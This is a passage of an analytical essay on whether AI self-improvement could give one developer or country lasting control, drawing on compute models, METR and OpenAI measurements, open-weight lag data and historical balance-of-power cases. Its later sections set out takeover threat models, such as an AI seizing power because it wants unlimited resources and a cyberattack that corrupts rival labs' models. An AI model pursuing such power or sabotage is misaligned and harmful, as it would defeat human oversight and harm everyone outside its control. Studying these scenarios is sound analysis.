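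The data behind these estimates are limited. Researchers can measure how much less computing a model needs to reach a fixed score, but they have only rough figures for the effort behind that improvement. Millidge is more pessimistic, because AI software has improved by a fairly constant percentage each year while the field has grown very fast, which suggests diminishing returns. He concedes that chips are a counterexample, since as far as he knows they kept improving exponentially without comparable growth in staff. He leans only weakly against very strong self-improvement.

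### Chips as a brake

Forethought's simple model leaves out experiments. Researchers test ideas by training AI models, which takes compute. A million AI researchers with no more chips than before might spend most of their time waiting for results.

Economists often describe such a mixture with a formula that has one adjustable number, ρ:

research speed = (½ L^ρ + ½ C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

L is the amount of research labour, human or artificial, and C is the compute available for experiments, both set to 1 at the start. If ρ is negative, neither can fully replace the other. Suppose ρ is −0.4 and compute stays fixed. Ten times as much labour makes research 2.4 times faster, a thousand times as much makes it 4.9 times faster, and even unlimited labour makes it at most 5.7 times faster.

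Once research reaches that ceiling, a better AI no longer speeds up the work, and φ falls from 2 − 1/r to 1 − 1/r, which is below 1 for every possible r. So self-improvement could look explosive at first, until a shortage of chips turned it into the kind of growth in which followers catch up proportionally. The leader would then need more chips than its rivals, as well as better software, to keep pulling away.

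In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) used ten years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to estimate how well labour can replace compute. In their basic model, the two are good substitutes. When they assumed instead that the most useful experiments get bigger as frontier models do, the two became complements and compute became a severe limit. Which result applies depends on whether small experiments can stand in for large ones. Davidson has argued that abundant AI researchers could get more out of each experiment by choosing it more carefully, running it on a smaller scale or stopping it early. That is plausible, but some methods that work in small models fail in large ones, and nobody can be sure which until they have tried them at scale.

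In OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), the company's researchers said what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its people. This suggests that compute is somewhat scarcer than staff, but answers to a hypothetical question about a modest loss are weak evidence about the effects of a thousandfold rise in labour. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) describes compute as a potential constraint on OpenAI's research that could matter more if other bottlenecks shrink.

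### Measurements from inside the companies

By late 2026 AI was clearly helping to build better AI. OpenAI found that in October its agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without help, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four- to eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. Success varied a good deal with the kind of work. Agents completed 79% of assignments to monitor training runs but only 25% of those to write code for the systems that serve models to users.

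None of this measures φ. A success rate can double because researchers have learned which tasks to hand over to AI agents, as OpenAI itself warned, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026). People also still supply most of the main ideas. The pretraining researchers credited humans with all the main ideas for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some described working out ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited the agent with key insights.

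Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks such data should make people more sceptical of a fast takeoff. From June to October, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than popular forecasts implied. Naam has a point about benchmarks, which favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark. But an assistant that often fails can still speed up research a great deal if its work is easy to check.

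The most direct evidence about speed comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Its best guess is that about 80% of the speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of its own AI (Rodriguez, 2026, *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*).

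Many people had expected a smaller speed-up. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Yudkowsky's *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) proposed a test for people who said that chip design was already a self-improving loop because engineers used computers. The test asks how much progress would slow down if Intel's engineers had to work with computers from 1998, or speed up if they received sealed ones from 2018. If progress would hardly change, the loop is weak. METR's 80% is an answer to the same kind of question about Anthropic. On that estimate, taking away the AI would remove most of the recent acceleration.

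This is not enough to estimate φ reliably. The equation implies that the growth rate, A′/A, equals g × A^(φ−1). If the growth rate rose 1.9-fold while capability rose tenfold, φ would be about 1.28, and if capability rose a hundredfold, about 1.14. Nobody knows how many times more capable the models became, because index points do not convert into a quantity of research. The calculation also attributes all of the acceleration to a better A, when part of it comes from AI taking over work that people used to do. That handover can give research a one-time speedup, but the equation describes the later stage, when AI does the research and only its own improvement can make it faster. A proper estimate of φ would require observing a developer at that stage with a fixed stock of chips, and no such developer exists yet.

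Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's concerns that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, which may exaggerate the gain, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Allowing for such problems, METR thinks the true speed-up could be from 1.3 to 3 times. It saw no major bottleneck for the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful, saying it could speed up other developers. Outsiders therefore cannot check much of the basis for the 80% figure. The redactions are an example of the secrecy that a local takeoff requires.

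OpenAI has been more open about one important measurement, the pretraining loss of its models. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model, in which it learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reported that this loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 and has since fallen below 0.8. The fall became much steeper in 2026.

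The change looks dramatic partly because the years before it were slow. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) observes that GPT-5.2 differed little from GPT-4, released almost three years earlier, because OpenAI made most of its progress in those years at later stages of training. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve may be partly an artefact of measurement. *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation. The record is good evidence that pretraining can still be improved, but much weaker evidence that each improvement is now helping to produce the next.

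Pachocki says that OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics after the company upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76, and that nobody could have predicted that threshold. If important abilities arrive like this, two developers whose models have nearly equal losses may differ greatly in what their models can do. A small lead would then matter even without runaway growth, at least until the follower crossed the same threshold.

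A leader can also pull away if its rivals don't get the same speed-up. A firm that makes two years of progress in one, while its rival makes one, adds a year to its lead every year. Anthropic's figure of 1.9 would therefore be alarming if its rivals had not sped up at all. OpenAI's version of a similar index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (2026), against 14 points a year since late 2024 in an estimate by the research group Epoch AI. That would be a speed-up of only 17%, but the two figures cover overlapping periods and come from different versions of the index. METR's estimate for Anthropic also includes unreleased models, so these figures can't show which firm is gaining on the other.

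## How quickly AI capability spreads to others

A developer whose AI speeds up its research pulls away from rivals only if they can't copy the results about as fast as they appear. Hanson expected a global takeoff largely because developers share and copy so much. Rivals can catch up through published research, staff who change jobs, training on a leader's outputs, open-weight releases, theft and independent discovery, though none of these gives them everything they need.

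### What a follower can copy

Ideas spread between AI developers through published research. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. But researchers rarely publish their training data, their failed attempts or the small adjustments that make a method work at scale, and the leading companies now publish much less than they used to.

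Rivals also learn from seeing that something can be done. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. Several other developers had reasoning models within months. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after the first. It estimates that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with about a tenth of o1's compute, though the figure for o1 is speculative.

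Such copying still takes time, because even a developer that understood a rival's new method on the day of release would have to train a model with it. That might take three months, during which the rival would continue its own work. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two other Chinese developers, use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which suggests that they can't copy most of what they need to know.

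Staff who change labs take unpublished knowledge with them, including which experiments failed, but they can't take the chips, the data or the rest of the team. They also move in both directions between leading labs and followers. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for China's lower cost of living. Job changes may therefore speed up the whole field without helping followers in particular.

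Training on a rival's outputs, usually called distillation, favours followers more clearly. A developer asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The new model picks up much of the stronger one's behaviour on the kinds of task the questions cover. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models, one with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition, close to R1's 79.8%, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%. The distillation used perhaps 4 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) of R1's output. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude.

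A follower that distils a stronger model doesn't get that model's weights, or the system of practice tasks on which the model learned by trial and error. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation makes up for much, but not all, of a tenfold shortage of compute.

In an essay on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic says Chinese laboratories are close to American ones in capability because of distillation and loopholes in American export controls. Anthropic competes with these laboratories, so it has an interest in this explanation. Mowshowitz partly agrees with it in *On Kimi K3*, which discusses a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026. Mowshowitz thinks distillation from Claude clearly contributed to the model but came nowhere near fully explaining its capability. Kimi K3 was also the largest open-weight model so far, with 2.8 trillion parameters.

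An open-weight release gives others a complete model, but seldom what they would need to make the next one. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, counted 16 notable open releases in a September report, and none came with a full account of its training data. Running the model can also be difficult. Most people who download Kimi K3 cannot run it, because its weights take up about 1.56 terabytes and the setup Mozilla lists for serving it to users has at least 64 specialised chips.

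Companies can also stop releasing their models openly. Meta published the weights of its Llama models for years but did not release those of Muse Spark. The research firm RedMonk found that developers are waiting longer between announcing a model and releasing its weights, increasingly for commercial reasons, according to *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* on the Japanese site @IT. Moonshot attached stricter licence terms to Kimi K3 than to its predecessor.

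A thief who copies a model's weights gets roughly what an open release would have provided. Meta's first LLaMA model leaked in 2023, about a week after the company began sharing it with selected researchers. Stolen code and research notes could be more useful, since they would also help the thief build later models, but the thief would still need the hardware. Soviet spies obtained a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, but Soviet engineers still had to find uranium and build a reactor before they could copy it.

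Independent discovery spreads a capability without any contact between developers. It is likely when several developers have similar chips, methods and staff, but it does little for anyone without the resources to repeat the research.

### How large a gap can last

A simple model shows how copying limits a lead. Let G be the natural logarithm of the leader's capability divided by the follower's. Suppose that the leader's own work makes G grow by d per year, while copying closes a fraction s of the gap per year:

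G′ = d − sG

The gap stops changing when G = d/s, and the leader is then e^(d/s) times as capable as the follower. If d is 0.5, the leader ends up 1.65 times as capable when s is 1, and 7.4 times as capable when s is 0.25. The gap also takes longer to settle when copying is slower. It moves halfway to its final value in about eight months when s is 1, and in almost three years when s is 0.25.

In this model, a leader who grows faster every year does not pull away forever, because a wider gap gives the follower more to copy. But doubling d from 0.5 to 1 squares the final ratio between them, so 1.65 becomes 2.7 and 7.4 becomes 55.

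Self-improvement can remove the limit on the gap. Suppose a more capable AI also gives its developer a larger speed advantage, so that d becomes d + kG. If s is larger than k, the gap settles at d/(s − k). With k at 0.5 and fast copying (s = 1), the leader settles 2.7 times ahead. With the same k and slow copying (s = 0.25), the gap keeps growing. The same feedback loop could therefore produce a global takeoff if developers share their work openly, but a local one if they keep it secret.

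The model assumes that copying happens at a steady rate, although a large open release may close much of the gap in a day. It also assumes that followers can use whatever they copy, but a company with a tenth of the leader's compute might know all the leader's methods and still remain behind.

Capability has no natural unit, so researchers usually measure the gap between leaders and followers in months. But as Millidge's formula implies, the same lag means a larger ratio between their capabilities when capability doubles faster. Mowshowitz makes this point about Kimi K3, which he put at least four months, and probably six, behind the best closed models. The lag was shorter than before, but models were improving more each month.

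### The measured lags

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the time between the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as well as each open-weight model and the day that open-weight model's weights became public. He took the scores from an index that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over time.

| Open-weight model | Developer's country | Weights public | Days behind at release |
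|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | United States | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | China | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | November 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | United States | December 2026 | 175 |

An open model's lag is shortest on the day it is released, and it then grows by a day every day until the next open release. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Ergo was 177. According to Raschka's figures, the best Chinese open-weight model is about three months ahead of the best American one, even though American companies lead among closed models.

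Europe has open-weight developers too, such as the Paris company Mistral, which has released the weights of several large models.

Epoch AI instead averages the lag over time. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, up from three months for 2023 to October 2025. This test is lenient because Epoch AI recalculated its index with randomly resampled benchmark scores and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in just 5% of the recalculations. When it required the open model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the lag rose to six months.

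The gap between countries looks somewhat longer. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven, and that every model at the frontier in that period was American. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026. It later found that GLM-5.2, which Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) released in June, performed about as well overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. These estimates aren't independent of the lags between open and closed models, since most of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

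The measured lag also depends on whether a benchmark is public, because developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or by letting the questions slip into its training data. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared 17 benchmarks and found open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. In October Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its main index so that 60% of it rested on private questions or answers. The gap between the best open and closed models went from three points to 12, with Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 46 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Kimi K3.1 Pro had scored 55 on the older version, according to Artificial Analysis's page for *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, but the two versions measure different things, so only the distance to the leader is worth comparing.

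Some skills spread more slowly than others. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities in October 2026, and about seven months on a test of visual reasoning with photographs of furniture assembly. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a cyber gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten for earlier models. *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by AISI and another government's institute, found that Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. In a separate test with 41 known flaws in browser software, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, whereas the best models did so about 20 times. Kimi K3 did better on the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself chose. According to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI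 Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), it beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of them and the older Claude Opus 4.8 on 30.

Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects to summarising the gap between open and closed models as a single number, because he thinks this hides which abilities open models have matched. He expects open models to be always catching up with closed ones.

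All these figures measure how long ago the leader reached the follower's present level. The follower may take much longer to reach the leader's present level, especially if the leader has just made a large advance. Nobody can measure that delay until the follower catches up, and extrapolation is risky. Mozilla, for example, estimated that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that each can complete. It calculated that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. But Mozilla campaigns for open models, and Epoch AI's longer record shows no such convergence.

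In 2026, the lag behind released closed models in general ability seems to be about four to eight months. The leading companies are closer to one another than that. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for about a year. After it lost first place in February 2024, the lead changed hands 17 times by July 2026, and the typical model held it for about seven weeks. This is strong evidence that no company has a long lead in released products.

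### Training without one big data centre

Open weights spread finished models, but someone with a lot of hardware still has to train them. A few projects try to spread the training as well, by linking machines in many places. The main obstacle is communication, because in ordinary training thousands of chips exchange results after every step, over connections far faster than an internet line. DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, lets each group of chips train separately for hundreds of steps before the groups combine their changes. In its first tests, on small models, it cut communication 500-fold without making the result worse.

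In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a version of DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, which has 10 billion parameters, on up to 112 data-centre chips across three continents. Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion parameters, followed in March 2026, and participants could join its training without permission. Each model learned from about a trillion tokens of text.

A common rule of thumb is that training takes six calculations per parameter for each token. That gives about 6 × 10^22 calculations for INTELLECT-1 and nearly 5 × 10^23 for Covenant-72B. Epoch AI's estimates for models from single developers are much higher, at 5.8 × 10^24 for Kimi K2.5, 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4 and, more speculatively, 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Covenant-72B used about a twelfth of the compute of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model from the same winter, and about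 a thousandth of Grok 4's.

Distributed projects don't seem to be catching up quickly. Their training compute grew nearly fivefold a year from INTELLECT-1 to Covenant-72B, while frontier compute grew about fourfold a year from GPT-4 to Grok 4. Two pairs of models are a weak basis for a trend, but at those rates distributed projects would need decades to close a thousandfold gap. They also rely on the same scarce chips as everyone else, and large companies can use the same methods to train a model across several of their own data centres.

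Distributed training might work better for the later stage of training, when a model learns by trial and error. Separate machines can make most of the attempts without constantly communicating, and Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way in 2025. However, Prime Intellect started from an open-weight model, so a single company had already done the most expensive part.

### Two discoveries close together

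In a joint statement in December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both had been testing unreleased models, and both findings came "in recent months". The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and began moving their own systems to newer standards that the findings do not affect.

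With two companies in this position, neither could count on keeping the dangerous secret to itself for long. The companies similarly point out in their statement that American laboratories are not the only ones and that adversaries could make the same discoveries.

The case supports rapid independent discovery, but exactly how rapid is uncertain. OpenAI and Anthropic are withholding the exact dates, so the interval between their discoveries could be days or several months. They also don't say whether they found the same weaknesses. The two companies are very similar, with comparable chips and methods and staff from the same small profession, so their success tells us little about how soon a company with a tenth of their compute would succeed. Their announcement may shorten that time, since everyone now knows there is something to find.

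It also shows how much the published lags can miss, because Raschka and Epoch AI compare released models, and these discoveries came from models that outsiders could not test. Suppose a closed developer uses a new model internally for three months before selling it, while an open developer publishes its weights at once. A measured lag of four months is then really seven. Followers hold models back too, which can make the real lag shorter than the measured one. Artificial Analysis had tested Kimi K3.1 Pro by 27 October, at least eight days before Moonshot released the weights. The correction needed is the closed developer's delay minus the follower's, which only the companies know.

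Secrecy hides the result and also lowers s in the gap model, because rivals can't distil a model they can't query and can't easily reproduce a method if they don't know what it achieved. Companies still have a strong reason to release good models, because customers pay for them. That reason weakens if a model becomes worth more for doing research inside the company than as a product.

Cryptography offers a precedent for a lead that stays hidden for years. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out in 1973 what became the RSA method of encryption. Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found it independently and published it in 1977. They appeared to be the first until GCHQ disclosed Cocks's work twenty years later, in 1997.

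## Whether a technical lead becomes lasting control

GCHQ had RSA four years before anyone else, but Britain gained no lasting power from it. To keep control, a leader must be both able and willing to stop its rivals from catching up. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) therefore asks whether the leading AI project will get a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages large enough for complete world domination, and whether it would then use that advantage to form a singleton.

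### From an advantage to a singleton

Whether one project completes the takeoff alone depends on how long the takeoff lasts compared with that project's lead. Bostrom looked at six military and space technologies of the twentieth century, from the atomic bomb to missiles with several warheads, and found that the gap between the first country and the second ranged from one month to five years. A takeoff lasting days would be shorter than any of those gaps, while one lasting decades would leave time for several projects to go through it at once.

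In a takeoff of medium length, much depends on when growth is fastest. Bostrom imagines a year-long takeoff, with nine slow months followed by three explosive ones, and a leader six months ahead of its rival. The leader finishes three months before the rival's explosive growth begins.

Bostrom examines the second question using the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949. Bertrand Russell and von Neumann favoured threatening or launching a first strike on the Soviet Union. The American government instead proposed the Baruch plan of 1946, under which an international agency would have controlled uranium mining and nuclear technology, and no great power could have vetoed punishment for breaking the rules. Stalin refused because the other members of the United Nations could easily have outvoted the Soviet Union.

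Bostrom gives several reasons why people in such a position hold back, and why an AI might not:

- Governments seldom risk everything they have in order to gain more. An AI could be built to want resources without limit, and would then accept worse odds.
- People can't predict how a seizure of power will turn out. A superintelligence might predict it better.
- Conspirators have to fear one another. If 60 people out of 100 can take power from the other 40, then 35 of the 60 can do the same to the remaining 25. A single AI has no such problem.
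- Conquest is terribly expensive. It would be cheaper for anyone who could disarm all other countries without killing people or destroying property.

Only the last reason applies fully to a government or company that merely owns an obedient AI. Its leaders would have better advice, but they would still distrust one another and might still be unwilling to take the gamble.

It is also doubtful that the United States had a decisive advantage that it declined to use. A commenter on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post about Bostrom's book, pointed out that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its army, territory and industry in 1941 and 1942. The few atomic bombs available in 1945 might not have crippled it either.

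An AI project would also have trouble turning intelligence into power before its lead ran out. Millidge thinks the fastest method would be a cyberattack on rival laboratories that deleted or quietly corrupted their models. Winning elections or buying up the world's chips would probably take longer than a lead of a few months. Christiano, commenting on Grace's post, noted that a project with a billion-dollar budget could become 10,000 times more productive and still account for only a modest fraction of world output. He thought a firm that came to dominate the economy would be more likely to have its assets confiscated than to rob everyone else.

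Bostrom expects a singleton eventually even if no project ever gets that far ahead. In his 2005 essay, he called it more likely than not, partly because human societies have grown from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international organisations. Better surveillance and lie detection might make central control easier. Demand for it could also grow, since only a singleton may be able to stop arms races or a wasteful scramble for space. The League of Nations and the United Nations each followed a world war, and another catastrophe might persuade countries to go further. A singleton that arose this way could be democratic.

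The historical trend is weaker evidence than it looks. International organisations have multiplied since 1945, but so have independent states, because the colonial empires broke up. Bostrom also grants that cryptography might make some kinds of central control harder.

### How much time a coalition has

A leader that is stronger than any single rival may still be weaker than all of them together. Millidge compares AI powers to players of strategy games such as *Civilization*. Against computer opponents, whoever gets ahead usually extends their lead, since more land supports more people, who produce more science and soldiers. Human opponents anticipate this and unite against the leader. After many rounds of diplomacy, the game often settles into two alliances of nearly equal strength.

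If everyone else combines at once, a little arithmetic gives the time they have. Let s be the leader's share of total capability and d the difference between its growth rate and everyone else's, with growth compounding continuously. The leader outweighs all the others together after

t = ln((1 − s)/s) / d

| Leader's share at the start | Grows 10 percentage points a year faster | Grows 100 points a year faster |
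|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4 years | 5 months |
| 25% | 11 years | 13 months |
| 10% | 22 years | 26 months |

Governments can negotiate an alliance and build things together in four years, but five months is barely enough time for them to agree on what is happening, particularly if the leader keeps its best models secret.

Even these times hold only if the coalition is complete and works perfectly. To match a leader with 40% of total capability, its members need two-thirds of everyone else's. If all the others join but lose 30% of their strength to poor coordination, they start with the equivalent of 42%. A leader growing 10 points faster overtakes them in six months, and one growing 100 points faster does so in 18 days. But allies who share their technology may grow faster than they did separately, which would give them more time.

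A more capable country can't necessarily compel others, because nuclear weapons let a country deter a much stronger one. A coalition might therefore survive even after the leader had outgrown it. Deterrence would fail if AI made it possible to find or disable the weapons, and in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that sufficiently strong AI could presumably upend it. Countries that expected this might act first. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* compares their position to Russia's if it heard that America would have nuclear weapons next year and had to choose between surrendering and trying something desperate against the weapons programme.

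### Why the others often fail to combine

Modern European history gives some reason to expect coalitions to stop one state from dominating the rest. Habsburg Spain, Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler each fought several great powers at once, and none kept control of the continent. The political scientist Christopher Layne describes a "seemingly ironclad rule" that other great powers resist and defeat a would-be hegemon, a state that seeks to dominate the others.

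The rule looks much less firm outside modern Europe. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) collects eight case studies from elsewhere, including ancient Assyria, Greece, India, China and Rome. Again and again, one state came to dominate. The editors offer several explanations. Resisting the leader benefits everybody, so each state is tempted to leave it to others. Weak states next to the leader may submit to avoid destruction, and stronger ones may join it for a share of the gains. Several states may look dangerous at once, and an alliance against the old leader can clear the way for a new one.

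Hui (2004), in *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics*, asks why the states of ancient China became one empire in 221 BC while those of early modern Europe did not, despite similarities such as frequent wars and shifting alliances. Hui argues that a state seeking domination can undermine an opposing coalition by bribing some members, deceiving others and attacking them one at a time. It can also reform its own army, taxes and administration, so that it needs fewer allies and holds on to what it conquers. Many European rulers instead hired mercenaries, borrowed heavily and sold public offices, which brought in resources quickly but weakened the state later.

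The Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru are an extreme case of a technical lead becoming lasting control. Cortés and Pizarro each began with a few hundred men, but far larger numbers of local people joined them against the Aztec and Inca rulers, and European diseases killed many of their opponents. A leading AI developer could similarly attract allies by offering access to its models, and countries left out would have good reason to ask for the same terms.

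A coalition may also fail to form because nobody thinks it can win. After the Soviet Union collapsed, many scholars expected other powers to unite against the United States. Simms (2011), in *Introduction: World out of balance*, compares the absence of such a coalition to Sherlock Holmes's dog that did not bark. Stuenkel (2015) discusses one explanation, from Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth, that the usual pressures on a leading state largely stop constraining it once its power passes a certain threshold. If so, the times in the table are too long, since potential allies would give up before the leader was stronger than all of them combined. But the United States of the 1990s did not become a singleton. It could not keep North Korea from building a bomb or China from growing into a rival.

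Millidge admits that games exaggerate how easily coalitions form. Players can talk instantly and care mainly about winning, while historical rulers had slow communications and other aims. In his view, internal revolts and corrupt officials did the most to limit empires before about the seventeenth century, and coalitions did so only later. AIs might communicate well enough to form better coalitions than people do, but a leading AI made of perfectly loyal copies would also avoid the revolts and corruption that held back large empires.

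The historical record doesn't justify relying on a leader's rivals to unite against it. They have been more likely to do so when the leader was easy to identify, grew slowly and had little to offer potential defectors.

### Outgrowing everyone else

A country might not need to defeat a coalition if it could simply become most of the world economy. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) sets military action aside and starts from an economy in which AI and robots do all the work. A larger economy then grows faster, as in Roodman's equation with B equal to 1:

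Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Suppose two blocs each have a growth rate that rises in proportion to their output. One starts with 60% of world output and grows at 3% a year, while the other starts with 40% and grows at 2%. If neither trades with or copies the other, the larger bloc's share reaches 69% after 20 years, 86% after 30 and 98% after 33.

The same equation puts any country with less than half of world output at a disadvantage, because the others can trade among themselves and form the larger bloc. The United States has about a quarter. Forethought notes that Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. But Britain never came near half of world output, and the comparison assumes that a lead in AI would be as hard to copy as a lead in steam and textiles. The United States and its allies together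 already have more than half, which makes a bloc a more likely candidate for lasting control than a single country.

Cutting off trade would hurt any country, since none can make advanced chips alone. Forethought thinks a country with more than half of world output might accept the loss if its economy were doubling so fast that it recovered within weeks. The country could also cut off trade gradually, or threaten to do so to get better terms.

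Copying is the more serious obstacle. American companies could earn enormous sums by selling AI advice to, for example, German factories that already have machines and workers. The factories would then build better robots, and those robots would build the next generation in Germany too. To prevent this, the American government would have to stop its companies from making these sales. Forethought thinks an allied bloc might stop such sales to shut out authoritarian rivals, as it already partly does with chips, or that a small group might stop them after seizing power.

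Members of such a bloc would also have to worry about being outgrown by their partners. If 51 equal partners out of 100 can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25. Bostrom's conspirators had the same worry. Forethought replies that a shared ideology, or commitments that AI makes enforceable, could hold the bloc together. It adds that a single country's government could stop part of its economy from breaking away.

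For a company, the task is harder still. Even with a monopoly on the best AI, it would need more physical capital than everyone else combined, and Forethought puts the world's stock at about $400 trillion. A company that started with $1 trillion would need nine doublings to pass that. If rivals would catch up in nine months, its factories and robots would have to double every month. Forethought originally expected each doubling to take about a year, so nine would take about nine years, but it later judged faster growth more plausible if an explosion in AI software came first. It still thinks a company is unlikely to outgrow the rest of the world, and governments would have strong reasons to intervene well before the ninth doubling.

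### How many powers can become one

Even if many powers emerge from the first transition, one may later come to dominate the others. This can happen without any decisive moment if one power grows at a slightly higher rate than the rest for long enough. Bostrom adds that a later breakthrough could turn a trivial lead into a decisive one. Suppose two superintelligent projects emerge a few days apart, and research now runs thousands of times faster than it did with human researchers. The leader might develop an overwhelming new technology within those few days. But if copying speeds up as much as research, the leader loses this advantage.

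The powers could also merge by treaty, to avoid war and share the gains. Bostrom sees difficulties with checking, enforcing and agreeing on such a treaty:

- Each side has to know that the others aren't cheating, and AI research can leave little physical trace. Lie detectors would help, but an official could order the cheating and then erase the memory of it, which might be easier still for a digital mind.
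- An agency that can enforce the treaty against its strongest member is already a singleton. The members would have to trust its design.
- An AI might bind itself publicly to refuse any deal that gives it less than 99% of the gains. Others could bind themselves to reject such offers, but whoever moves first has the advantage.

Bostrom thinks agreement could come almost immediately if it comes at all. Millidge suggests an obvious bargain, in which AIs divide the universe in proportion to their power on Earth. But the parties would have to trust each other to keep the bargain, and the Baruch plan failed because that kind of trust was missing. Better inspection technology will help only if it improves faster than technology for hiding things.

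Control of access to space could make a temporary advantage permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever collects the rest will have far more energy than everyone who stays on Earth. Forethought notes that a country with 90% of world output might lose that position as others caught up with its technology. If it first claimed 90% of the solar system's resources, matching its technology would not be enough to end its dominance. It is much less clear whether a country with 60% of world output could take nearly everything, since the others would see the danger and might try to stop it.

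Millidge thinks settled regions of space would be very hard to conquer, because defenders would have a long time to prepare. An AI that kept its rivals from launching probes could therefore end up with most of the reachable universe, even if those rivals survived on Earth. But it might have to enforce the ban for thousands or even millions of years, and one group that got away could undo it. Under Bostrom's definition, even a world government would not be a singleton if independent colonies lay within reach.

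A world with several powers could persist if growth slowed as powers got larger, so that the leader levelled off and others caught up. It would also help if followers kept copying the leader, weaker powers could still deter attack, and new powers emerged. Kaufman and colleagues note that Russia and the United States preserved the European balance by joining it from outside. A global system has no outside powers left to join it, but new AI developers might play that part if they could get chips and energy. The powers need not be at peace, however. Bostrom mentions endless conflict as one way a singleton might never form.

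### Whether many powers would be better

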